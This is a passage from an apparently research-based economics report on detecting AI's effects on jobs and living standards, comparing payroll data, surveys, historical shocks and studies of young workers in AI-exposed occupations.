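These results suggest that a shift towards automation in an occupation could be a warning before hiring slows. But they don't yet show that the shift comes first. The usage data date from 2025 and 2026, after much of the fall in employment, and firms already cutting staff may have turned to AI to fill the gaps. A better test would be whether this year's usage data predict next year's hiring. The data also cover only one company's models, so they would miss an insurer that processes its claims with another company's.

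### How far to trust the 19 percent

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as early, descriptive signs, not estimates of AI's effect. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes it. But their other checks raise doubts.

Employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI was already diverging before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, probably because office work could continue from home. This relative employment had fallen back to near its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, and has since fallen about 17 points further. A return to normal can't explain the drop since 2022, but the earlier decline makes it hard to tell when AI began to contribute.

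Education matters more. The gap between the most and least exposed quintiles is about 18 points, but it falls to 9 and is only weakly significant after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. One explanation is that the job market for graduates worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Another is that AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. We can't tell from the payroll records which explanation is right.

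National surveys also show a weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, which is within the survey's margin of error. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and leaves out new ones, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at firms it doesn't cover.

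The study has also changed how it calculates its headline figure. The first version, in August 2025, reported a 13 percent relative decline, and the November version reported 16 percent. Both figures came from a regression that adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole, such as a general hiring freeze. The August 2026 version instead leads with the plain comparison, which gives 19 percent. By that comparison, the shortfall was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points, not the six between the first and latest headline figures.

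The evidence from the regression has weakened. The economists improved their matching of job titles to occupations, added newer data and applied the original rules for choosing firms. The estimated decline for the most exposed quintile then more than halved and was no longer statistically significant, although the estimate for the next quintile held up. They disclose this and say they now prefer the plain comparison because it needs no modelling choices. The comparison is easier to check, but it can't separate the effect of AI from trouble at firms that happen to employ many exposed young workers, which was the regression's purpose.

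### Why a monthly signal took 33 months to appear

ADP's records were available almost immediately, but the first version of the study came out 33 months after ChatGPT's release. That is longer than the 22 months it took for a hardship to appear in the US spending results.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the harm probably did not begin on the day of ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, 2026) reported that the decline became significant only in 2024 once they adjusted for changes at each firm. They concluded that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. Counting from 2024, the delay was 8 to 20 months. The 2024 date is uncertain, though, because it comes from the same kind of regression that later proved sensitive to changes in the data.

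The data were available during those months, but the gap had to grow large enough to stand out, and someone had to think of splitting workers by both age and AI exposure. An analyst who watched only total employment would have seen no damage in August 2025 and would see little now.

Researchers can work much faster now that they know where to look. The August 2026 version of the ADP payroll study appeared about six weeks after the end of the period it covered. But they can work this fast only when tracking harm they have already found. If AI next took work from freelance translators in their fifties, the study's sample would not include them, and someone would have to notice the problem another way.

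### Why job advertisements are harder to read

A firm usually advertises a job weeks before anyone starts work, so job advertisements should give an even earlier warning than payrolls. Advertisements are also public, and companies that collect them can count them daily.

Job postings were a useful signal partly because they took effort to write. A manager who had to spend an afternoon describing a job would normally do so only if she meant to fill it. With a chatbot she can write the advertisement in a minute, so she may post one for a job she is only considering. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Emma Wiles and John Horton (2025), who found that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs and be less intent on filling them.

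Suppose employers in one city used to post 100 advertisements for junior accountants and hire 60 people. If they now post 140 and hire 45, advertisements have risen by 40 percent while hiring has fallen by a quarter. This distortion is probably worst for junior office work, where accurate counts matter most, because firms that use AI to write advertisements may also use it to do that work. It could help explain why Hartley and colleagues found no clear fall in advertisements for exposed occupations in their main analysis, though nobody appears to have tested this.

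An analyst could adjust for the change by tracking how many advertisements lead to a hire, but that requires hiring records. Payroll entries are much harder to inflate, because each one costs the employer a salary.

### Stanford's AI Economic Indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes three dashboards based on this approach. Its *Canaries Dashboard* updates the payroll results every month, using data from 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022. It covers more than 730 occupations and has enough detail to compare small groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile, for example, women's employment has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year since ChatGPT's release and men's by 2.5 percent. But young women have also fared worse than young men in the least exposed jobs, so AI may not explain the difference. The lab cautions that the dashboard shows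 correlations and does not represent the whole labour market.

The Adoption Monitor gathers surveys of how many people and firms use AI, but these surveys disagree even on whether use is rising or falling. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, Hartley and colleagues recorded a fall in the share of workers using generative AI, while two other surveys found it still rising towards 50 percent. A government therefore can't yet track AI use as reliably as it tracks the unemployment rate.

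The third dashboard checks for signs that AI is transforming the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 statistical series on output, productivity, interest rates, capital, software and energy. The lab compares each series' average over the latest year with the range expected from its behaviour before 2020. It counts an average in the top 5 percent of that range as strong evidence of a transformation, and one in the next 15 percent as mild evidence.

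In July 2026 the lab rated two series as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. The strong ones were the share of national income that goes to owners of capital and the share of businesses' fixed assets made up of software and research. Both were rising long before ChatGPT, so AI may have little to do with them yet. The lab chose series in which a transformation should "ultimately become visible", so this dashboard is not designed to give early warning.

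None of the three dashboards records what households spend, what they go without, how they use their time or how they feel. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also plans to measure consumer surplus, which would capture what people gain from AI but not what they lose. In an earlier version of the tracker, the lab noted that if human work earns a shrinking share of income, the usual way of distributing resources will come under strain. But a rising share for capital can't show which families are getting poorer, or whether the government is making up their losses.

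### From a missing job to a lower living standard

The 19 percent shortfall could widen even if nobody were out of work. Suppose there are 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed ones. If five graduates become care aides instead of claims clerks, the split becomes 95 to 105. The shortfall is then nearly 10 percent, although all 200 have jobs. Such shifts may account for part of the 19 percent. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses, and total employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 percent. That is still a poor result, because employment grew in every older age group, but it is much less alarming than a 19 percent fall would be.

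Whether those five graduates are worse off depends on what care work pays and whether they wanted to do it. The payroll data show even less about people who leave the sample. If an insurer hires two fewer clerks, one of the people it would have hired might earn a similar salary at a small brokerage that doesn't use ADP. The other might work 15 hours a week in a café and move back in with his parents. Both would be missing from the sample.

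Hardship depends just as much on family circumstances. The graduate in the café may eat as well as before if his parents earn well, while another family may have been counting on a daughter's first pay cheque to cover the rent. Payroll records can also overstate the immediate hardship of an older worker who loses a job but draws benefits, and they don't show when those benefits run out.

In other cases payroll records understate hardship. If a clerk still earns $3,500 a month but her electricity and rent go up by $200, her payroll record stays the same even though she has less to live on. Adjusting her pay for national inflation would not reveal a price rise that affected only her town.

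Researchers could close some of this gap by linking payroll records to tax, benefit and survey data, which would let them follow people to their next job and see the rest of their household's income. The anonymised ADP sample is not linked in this way. A cheaper option is to use payrolls to decide whom to interview. If hiring of young claims clerks drops in Ohio, a survey agency could ask several hundred recent applicants for those jobs whether they found other work, how much it pays and whether they have fallen behind on bills.

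### Harms that never reach a payroll

AI could make people poorer without changing their jobs or base pay, for example through higher prices or wrongful benefit decisions. If a retired woman sends $8,000 to a scammer who uses AI to imitate her grandson's voice, payroll records won't show the loss.

Payroll data can also miss harm at work, such as a job that becomes more stressful for the same hours and salary. Many illustrators and copywriters are self-employed, so payroll data doesn't cover them. If one of them loses half her clients to AI, the loss might not appear in official figures until she files her tax return the following year.

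## Which measures moved first in earlier economic shocks

If payrolls give the earliest warning, employment should have changed before living standards in past economic shocks. Four shocks offer a partial test: British industrialisation, the growth of Chinese imports after 2000, the 2008 recession and the COVID-19 pandemic. For an early warning, when a measure moved matters less than when someone could read it. Historians can now show that British wages stalled around 1800, but nobody could have looked that up at the time.

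### British industrialisation

For much of the industrial revolution, British workers produced more without earning much more. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, found that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, which are wages adjusted for prices, rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years real wages grew faster, rising by 123 percent while output per worker rose by 90 percent. Allen named the pause in wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, around the time the pause was ending.

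Between 1780 and 1840, British wages fell behind output by less than half a percentage point a year on average. Even a modern statistical agency could mistake so small a gap for noise, and Britain had no official figures for wages or output at the time. Allen relied mainly on estimates that economic historians published in the 1990s, about 150 years after the pause ended.

Working hours seem to have increased before wages stalled. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth reconstructed people's days from what witnesses told English courts they had been doing at the time of a crime. He found that the working year grew much longer between the 1750s and 1800, mainly because people stopped taking Mondays and religious holidays off. Some families probably worked more to buy goods that hadn't existed before, so the longer hours may not have been a sign of hardship.

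Heights, which partly reflect nutrition and illness in childhood, changed later. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory found in military records that men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century were shorter than men born just before them. The army measured these men only when they enlisted, nearly twenty years after the hungriest part of their childhood. Some historians doubt the finding because the kind of man who volunteered also changed.

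Economists still disagree about the pause. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen believes. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that workers' buying power grew more slowly than output per worker, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the prices of what workers bought, such as food, rose faster than the prices of what they made. In that case, a government that tracked only labour's share would have missed the slow growth in workers' buying power.

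### Chinese imports after 2000

China's manufacturing exports began rising in 1992, surged after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and levelled off around 2010, according to Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock*. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) estimate in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* that competition from these exports eliminated between 1.5 and 2 million US manufacturing jobs from 2000 to 2007, about a quarter of all the manufacturing jobs lost in those years.

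The monthly jobs figures showed factory employment falling, but economists did not recognise how much of the fall came from Chinese imports, or how badly it had hurt particular places, until *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2012) compared areas with more and less exposure to those imports. A draft was circulating in 2011, the working paper came out in May 2012, and a journal published it in October 2013. Recognition therefore came about ten years after China joined the World Trade Organization, when imports had already stopped surging.

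Paul Krugman, quoted in *DeLong vs. Krugman on globalization* (2018), said that economists, himself included, had made "a major mistake" by asking how trade affected broad classes of labour rather than workers in particular industries and communities. According to the IMF's *Righting Globalization’s Wrongs* (2026), economists also misunderstood how concentrated manufacturing was, how much lasting damage a factory closure does to a town, and how slowly people move away. The 33-month delay in the payroll evidence on AI had a similar cause.

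The harm reached living standards too. Low-wage workers earned less, more children lived in poor single-parent households, and more working-age adults died from drug overdoses. But researchers measured these effects over periods of several years, so we can't tell which came first.

Autor and colleagues attribute 56 percent of the long-term decline in manufacturing employment in exposed areas to fewer young workers entering manufacturing. This pattern resembles the slow hiring that payroll data now show in jobs exposed to AI.

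By 2013, total employment in these areas had recovered because new jobs in shops, clinics and schools had made up for the lost factory jobs. However, the new jobs mostly paid less, and they went largely to young people, women and immigrants. The people who had worked in the factories in 2000 still earned less in 2019 than similar workers elsewhere. An official who tracked only total employment in each area would have concluded that the crisis was over and missed the lasting harm to the original workers.

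### The 2008 recession

The US economy entered recession in December 2007, but the committee of economists that dates recessions did not announce this until a year later. Some measures gave a much earlier warning.

| Measure | When it moved | When someone could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll jobs | Early 2008 | Within about a month |
| Satisfaction with living standards | Spring 2008 | Within days, from Gallup's daily poll |
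| Poverty, estimated from a monthly survey | June 2008 | July 2008, if anyone had calculated it |
| Household spending, adjusted for inflation | Summer 2008 | October 2008 |
| Time use | From 2008 | June 2009 |
| Official poverty rate | During 2008 | September 2009 |
| Households short of food | By December 2008 | November 2009 |

Jobs moved first in this list, but only by a small margin. Deaton found that people became less satisfied with their living standards before the unemployment rate rose, but employers had already begun cutting jobs by then. Gallup's daily poll started too late to show whether people felt worse before the recession began. The order of the last three rows is also uncertain, because annual surveys can't show which month a change started.

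In Britain, wellbeing data showed little sign of recession. *Well-Being During Recession in the UK* cites a Gallup report in which average wellbeing stayed close to seven out of ten from 2005 to 2010, despite the country's longest recession on record. This may be partly because the figures were annual. Annual figures would have blurred even the short-lived fall in Americans' ratings.

### The COVID-19 pandemic

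In March 2020 most existing measures moved within weeks of each other. Card spending and new claims for unemployment benefit changed sharply mid-month. The Labor Department publishes claims every Thursday for the previous week, so the first surge was public by 26 March. Employment fell by 14 percent in April, and the official figures came out on 8 May. A public tracker of card spending and the first results of the Census Bureau's hardship survey followed later that month.

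Spending was among the first measures to move in the COVID-19 pandemic, but it was a poor guide to hardship. *Income and Poverty in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Han, Meyer and Sullivan, 2020) reports that, after inflation, total household spending fell 13 percent in April 2020 while disposable income rose 13 percent. It also cites bank-account research that found savings grew, especially among people who previously had low incomes. People spent less mainly because restaurants and shops had closed, not because they had run out of money.

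Gallup began a daily wellbeing survey for the pandemic on 13 March 2020, according to *Quantifying COVID-19 policy impacts on subjective well-being*. The survey started quickly but had no earlier readings of its own for comparison. The American Time Use Survey stopped interviewing from mid-March to early May, so it has no diaries from the weeks when Americans' days changed most. Its 2020 results did not appear until July 2021.

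### Poverty estimates within weeks

During the pandemic, Han and colleagues also developed a faster way to estimate poverty. Every month, some households in the Current Population Survey report their family's total cash income over the past 12 months. The researchers compared these reports with the official poverty line and could publish estimates within weeks, while the official figures for 2020 were not due until September 2021. Two of them, Meyer and Sullivan, usually prefer to measure consumption, but the team used income because detailed spending data would have arrived too late.

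The poverty rate fell from 10.9 percent in January and February 2020 to 9.4 percent between April and June, even though employment had collapsed. Han and colleagues attribute the fall to stimulus payments and larger unemployment benefits. They estimate that the rate would have reached 13.5 percent in June without government payments.

They also applied the method to the 2008 recession and found poverty rising by June 2008. That result could have been published in July, 14 months before the official figures showed a rise. But they made the calculation in 2020, when they already knew a recession had followed. The monthly estimates are noisy, and an analyst in July 2008 might reasonably have waited for more data.

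Asking about a whole year's income also makes the measure slow to react. Suppose a family of four earned $3,000 a month and then lost all its income. Three months later, it would still report $27,000 for the past year, just above the 2020 poverty line of about $26,200, so it would not count as poor until the fourth month.

*Comparing the Performance of Monthly Poverty Measures* (Parolin, Collyer and colleagues, 2022) tested the poverty estimates by Han and colleagues against eight signs of distress in the Census Bureau's hardship survey, such as lack of food, late rent and anxiety. From April 2020 to May 2022, distress tended to be higher in months when the estimates showed less poverty. Their correlation with lack of food was −0.31 (1 means that two measures move together perfectly, and −1 that they move in exactly opposite ways). The share of adults without a job tracked lack of food better,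 with a correlation of 0.42, and a rival measure based on each month's income did better still, at 0.58.

Parolin and colleagues helped to create the rival measure, and a month-by-month test is demanding for an estimate of annual poverty. But they also identified that the estimates left out food assistance and two large tax credits, and adding these made the estimates follow hardship much more closely. The official poverty rate had a similar problem. Figures published in September 2021 showed that it had risen from 10.5 to 11.4 percent, while the Census Bureau's broader measure, which counts stimulus payments and tax credits, had fallen from 11.8 to 9.1 percent. If governments respond to AI by paying people who lose work, fast poverty estimates will need to count those payments, or they may show poverty rising when it is falling.

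### Which episode AI would most resemble

If AI displaces people gradually, the closest earlier shock is the one from Chinese imports. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI's output on thousands of text-based tasks. It found that AI was improving broadly across the tasks rather than suddenly mastering one kind after another, and concluded that governments still have time to build institutions that can respond. Under gradual displacement, harm would build up over years, mostly through jobs that young people don't get, while national totals looked healthy.

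Factories were concentrated in certain towns, so researchers could discover the damage by comparing places. AI's effects would be harder to find because translators and claims clerks are more spread out. When they lose work, house prices and tax revenue may not fall noticeably in any one town. Researchers would need to compare occupations instead, using scores of AI exposure that disagree with one another.

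Engels' pause is the better comparison if AI holds down pay across the economy instead of harming particular groups. Allen (2021) argues in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* that average real wages in Britain and the United States have similarly stayed flat since the 1970s while output per worker grew. If AI held down pay, the effect could therefore look like a continuation of that trend.

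Even if AI improves steadily, layoffs could come suddenly, for example if firms waited for a recession and then replaced many workers at once. The closest match would be 2008, when job counts and people's satisfaction fell within months and the official poverty figures followed more than a year later. But people's ratings of their lives might hold up this time if share prices rose. If the government quickly replaced most of the lost pay, the pattern might be closer to 2020, when employment and poverty fell together. In either case, spending would change differently than in 2020, because AI would not close restaurants as the pandemic did.

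Four episodes are too few to show which measures generally move first. Daily polls and card records did not exist during industrialisation or when China joined the World Trade Organization, so a measure may seem to have moved first only because nobody was recording the others. The four shocks were also large enough for economists to study, so the comparison leaves out smaller harms that no statistic revealed, and those may be the best guide to AI's first effects.

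### When one clerk's lost job would reach the statistics

Suppose an insurance claims clerk in Ohio works her last day on Friday 15 January 2027. She lives alone, gets no severance pay, and her monthly income falls from $4,000 in wages to $1,800 in unemployment benefit. The table gives the first published figure that would include her loss if she were in the data and publishers kept to their recent timing. One clerk barely affects any total, so people might not notice the change.

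| Measure | First published figure | Months after the job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Official payroll count | Early March 2027 | Less than 2 |
| Bank card spending | Mid-March 2027 | 2 |
| Stanford's payroll results | About mid-April 2027 | 3 |
| Quarterly wellbeing poll | April to June 2027 | 3 to 5 |
| Time-use survey | Late June 2028 | 17 |
| Census Bureau's deprivation index | September 2028 at the earliest | 20 |
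| Annual spending survey | Late October 2028 | 21 |

The official payroll survey counts everyone paid for any part of the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. The clerk would therefore still count as employed in January and drop out of the count in February, whose figures normally come out in early March. Stanford's estimate assumes that her employer uses ADP and that the researchers again publish about six weeks after the month ends. If she claimed unemployment benefit in the week after her last day, the weekly claims count would include her sooner, on 28 January, but that count doesn't record her occupation.

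Bank of America reports each month's card spending the following month. If the clerk behaved like the households that Ganong and Noel studied, she would first cut her spending by about 6 percent, and that cut would show up in the March report. Her benefits would run out in late July, and the larger cut that followed would show up in the September report.

The date for the wellbeing poll is the least certain, because Gallup is a private company and doesn't follow an official release calendar. Gallup interviewed about 5,500 people a quarter in 2025, so the clerk would almost certainly not be among them, though others in her position might be.

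The date for the spending survey is based on the timing of the latest release. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026) came out on schedule on 29 October 2026, 21 months after the end of January 2025. The previous year's edition, *Consumer Expenditures* (2025), did not come out until 19 December. A repeat of that delay would push the clerk's date back to December 2028, 23 months after she lost her job.

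The Bureau kept to the October date in 2026 despite having less data than usual. The interviews lost to the 2025 shutdown would normally have supplied about two-thirds of the interview survey's data on August and September spending, so the Bureau tripled the weight of the answers it did have for those two months, as Stockburger and Perrins (2026) explain in *Addressing missing consumer expenditure data due to the 2025 lapse in appropriations*. Two expert panels had advised the Bureau to put timely publication first.

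Government shutdowns can also delay the faster figures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes each month's national spending about four weeks after the month ends, but *Personal Income and Outlays, December 2025* (2026) appeared on 20 February 2026, about three weeks late.

The date for the deprivation index is when the Census Bureau usually publishes the survey data behind it, and the index itself may come later. A worker who loses her job in January 2027 might not count as deprived on that basis alone. In Colombia, she would not pass the official poverty index's 12-month unemployment mark until January 2028, too late for the 2027 results expected in April 2028. The unemployment indicator could first include her in the 2028 results, due in April 2029, 27 months after she lost her job.

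Even the near-real-time poverty method would take about a year to count her as poor. If she earned $4,000 a month until January and received $1,800 a month in benefits until July, her income over the previous 12 months would stay above the poverty line for a single person until about the end of 2027. The estimate that counted her as poor would appear a few weeks later, roughly six months after her benefits ran out.

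## How small a harm each measure can see, and whether it can be traced to AI

A published figure could include the Ohio clerk's lost job within two months, but nobody would notice the change until many other clerks had lost work too. Survey averages move a little by chance between rounds because each round usually reaches different people. A harm has to affect more people to stand out when the survey interviews fewer people or their answers vary more widely.

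The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a given sample would usually reveal. For a difference between the averages of two groups, it is about

2.8 × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary around the average, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The 2.8 is 1.96 plus 0.84. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no true difference, and adding 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

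### How many job losses a wellbeing poll would miss

A poll the size of Gallup's, with about 5,500 adults a quarter, could detect a gap as small as about 0.21 of a step on the ladder between workers in jobs highly exposed to AI and everyone else. This assumes that 60 percent of the adults work, a quarter of those workers are in highly exposed jobs, and the standard deviation is two steps. The exposed group would then have about 830 people and the other group 4,670, so the smallest detectable gap is 2.8 × 2 × √(1/830 + 1/4,670).

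A rise of 10 percentage points in the exposed group's unemployment would be a disaster for those occupations, but it would lower the group's average life rating by only 0.08 of a step, because unemployed people rate their lives about 0.8 of a step lower than full-time employees do. One quarter's poll would reliably detect the job losses only if unemployment in the group rose by about 26 points.

Pooling several quarters lowers the detection threshold slowly, because halving it takes four times as many interviews. Detecting a fall of 0.08 would take about seven quarters. If part of the 0.8 predates the job loss and the true effect is 0.67, detection would take about ten quarters, and unemployment would have to stay high throughout.

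Even these figures are optimistic. The formula treats the respondents as a simple random sample, but pollsters reach some people more easily than others and have to weight the answers to compensate. If weighting adds as much noise as losing a third of the interviews, the threshold rises from 0.21 to 0.26. Exposed workers may also have rated their lives differently from other people before AI arrived, so an analyst has to look for a change in the gap between the two groups. Comparing one quarter with one earlier quarter raises the threshold from 0.21 to 0.30, though averaging over many earlier quarters would bring it back down.

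Choosing whom to interview makes a bigger difference. If half of the 5,500 respondents came from exposed jobs, the threshold would fall to 0.15. With about 20,000 respondents, split evenly between exposed and other jobs, a single quarter's data would be enough to detect the 0.08.

The poll is much better at detecting widespread fear. If every exposed worker's rating fell by a quarter of a step because of worry about AI, three months of interviews would probably show it, even if nobody had lost a job.

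### The same sum for deprivation, spending and time

The table repeats the calculation for the other families, again with a 10-point rise in unemployment among exposed workers. Each row assumes simple random sampling, with 15 percent of the sample in the exposed group. The standard deviations are plausible guesses, so the results are rough.

| Measure and sample | Assumed standard deviation | Smallest detectable gap | Effect of the job losses | Data needed |
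|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life evaluation, 5,500 people a quarter | 2 steps | 0.21 of a step | 0.08 of a step | 7 quarters |
| Rent arrears, 5,000 people a month | 30 points | 3.3 points | 2 points | 3 months |
| Spending, 20,000 households a year | 80 percent of the average | 4.4 percent | 0.6 percent | 55 years |
| Paid work, 3,050 weekday diaries a year | 4 hours | 34 minutes | 42 minutes | 1 year |

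The row on rent describes a hypothetical monthly survey with new respondents each time. It assumes that 10 percent of people are normally behind on rent and that a fifth of those who lose a job fall behind.

Time diaries are relatively sensitive to job loss because it removes most of a working day, taken here as about seven hours on an average weekday after allowing for holidays and sick leave. One year of the American survey might therefore be enough to detect the losses, although the results would arrive late.

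The spending survey is poor at detecting harm because rich and poor households spend such different amounts, while a newly unemployed household cuts its spending by only about 6 percent. Even if everyone who had lost a job had also run out of benefits and cut spending by about a fifth, the survey would need five years of data. A bank would need about 1.1 million accounts, which a large bank has, but it would also need to know which customers worked in jobs exposed to AI.

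### How comparing occupations points to AI

Detecting a fall doesn't show what caused it. Researchers usually look for AI's effect by comparing how two groups change over time, a method called difference-in-differences. If claims clerks' average life rating fell from 7.0 to 6.7 while electricians' fell from 7.0 to 6.9, the clerks' rating fell by 0.2 more. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as inflation, cancels out. The 0.2 measures AI's effect only if the two groups' ratings would have changed by the same amount without AI.

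In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic applied this method to US unemployment. They began with a score they call observed exposure, based on the tasks that make up about 800 occupations. They counted a task as covered if a language model could at least double the speed of doing it, alone or with extra software, and if people already used Claude for it at work often enough. Covered tasks got full weight for automation and half weight for augmentation.

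An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. Tasks where people use Claude as a helper count half as much as tasks they fully automate. For example, a bookkeeper who spends half her time on fully automated tasks, 30 percent on helper tasks, and 20 percent on tasks with no coverage would score 65 percent. Computer programmers scored 75 percent, and cooks and bartenders scored zero.

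Language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but the measure based on actual use of Claude covered only 33 percent. Anthropic has published the scores so that others can test them.

Massenkoff and McCrory then compared the quarter of workers with the highest exposure scores with the 30 percent who scored zero, using the Current Population Survey, which records unemployed people's previous jobs. The unemployment gap between the groups had widened slightly since ChatGPT's release, but the change was too small to distinguish from zero. They also tried different cutoffs for high exposure, looked at young workers separately, and replaced the survey answers with records of unemployment benefit claims. They found no clear effect in any of these checks.

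Anthropic estimates that the method could detect a relative rise in unemployment of about one percentage point. About 3 percent of the most exposed workers were unemployed, so a rise of that size would increase the number out of work by about a third. The method is still far more sensitive than the wellbeing poll, which could not detect a rise smaller than about 8 points, even with three years of interviews pooled.

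But an average over three years can hide recent harm. If unemployment among exposed workers had risen by 2 points, but only in the last six months, the three-year average rise would be a third of a point, well below what the researchers could detect. An early warning needs a separate estimate for recent months, even though it will be noisier.

The survey has no previous occupation to record for graduates who never get a first job, so Anthropic also tracked how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. Their rate of entry into exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, relative to unexposed ones. The result was barely statistically significant, and some of those who did not enter exposed occupations may have stayed in their existing jobs or gone back to college.

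Newer evidence points towards harm. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Cleveland Fed paper from November, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. Workers were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs faster. Kaymak had later data than the Anthropic researchers and measured exposure by what AI can do, whether or not people were using it. Either difference could explain why the results conflict.

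### When everyone is harmed together

Comparing groups fails if AI harms both of them. If AI lowered clerks' and electricians' ratings by 0.3 each, the difference between the two declines would be zero. Anthropic acknowledges this limit and would not attribute a parallel rise in unemployment among all workers to AI.

The harm can also spread from one group to the other. Laid-off clerks might apply for warehouse jobs and push down pay there, making warehouse workers a poor comparison group. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years among both young graduates and young people without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not the cause. A general slowdown is a good explanation, but graduates who couldn't find office work might also have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to people without degrees.

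To trace higher electricity bills to AI, an analyst would have to compare places near new data centres with similar places further away. Comparing occupations wouldn't help, because a clerk and an electrician on the same street pay the same rate. A random check of the files can reveal wrongful benefit decisions directly, without a comparison group.

### Why studies of jobs disagree

Researchers have much better data on jobs than on living standards, but they still disagree about how AI has affected employment. Much of the disagreement comes from counting different workers. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, which describes research with the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, reports that the mix of occupations across the whole workforce stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that later work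 from Yale found no link between AI exposure and total employment.

Those results are compatible with the 19 percent shortfall among young workers in the ADP payroll data. That shortfall amounts to at most 1.4 percent of all the jobs in the sample, and the Current Population Survey, which Yale used, is too small to reveal it.

Government records suggest that the shortfall isn't limited to ADP's customers. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses official data that match workers to employers. In the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. But the paper classifies people by industry rather than occupation, so the exposed group includes a receptionist at a software company and may leave out a programmer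 at a hospital.

The timing also makes AI harder to identify as the cause. Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT came out, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. Some of the trends seem to have shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic, and changes in interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment.

Remote work is a stronger rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They argue that remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so employers prefer experienced people. The effects of remote work and AI are difficult to separate because the same jobs tend to be exposed to both. Rankings of jobs by their exposure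 to each have a correlation of 0.77, with software developers near the top of both and electricians near the bottom.

Lambert and Schindler found that a large difference between occupations (two standard deviations) in either AI exposure or suitability for remote work predicted a drop of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, when each factor was considered separately. When they estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that remote work made about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts senior instead of junior, relative to hires of construction carpenters.

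When two explanations overlap this much, the analysis tends to favor the one measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler tested this with simulations and found that the AI score would have to be implausibly inaccurate to reverse their result. However, they simulated random errors, and the AI score's errors may be systematic, because AI has improved faster at some tasks than others. They also studied the balance between junior and senior hires, so their result can't show whether AI reduced hiring at both levels.

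The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) argues that remote work alone would not naturally produce the pattern in the payroll data, where losses are greatest among the youngest workers and in jobs that people use AI to automate. The age pattern does little to distinguish AI from remote work, since remote work should also hurt beginners most. The link with automation is better evidence for AI, though the usage data are recent. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 was related to whether jobs could be done remotely. They found no significant overall rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

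Another approach is to compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The study ruled out average effects of more than 2 percent on users' earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. Young people's employment had fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that didn't.

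By contrast, an American study by Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises, found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to other firms. The study counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work, which is a much bigger commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot. In Denmark, about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work even where their employer did not promote them, which blurred the comparison between workplaces. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work.

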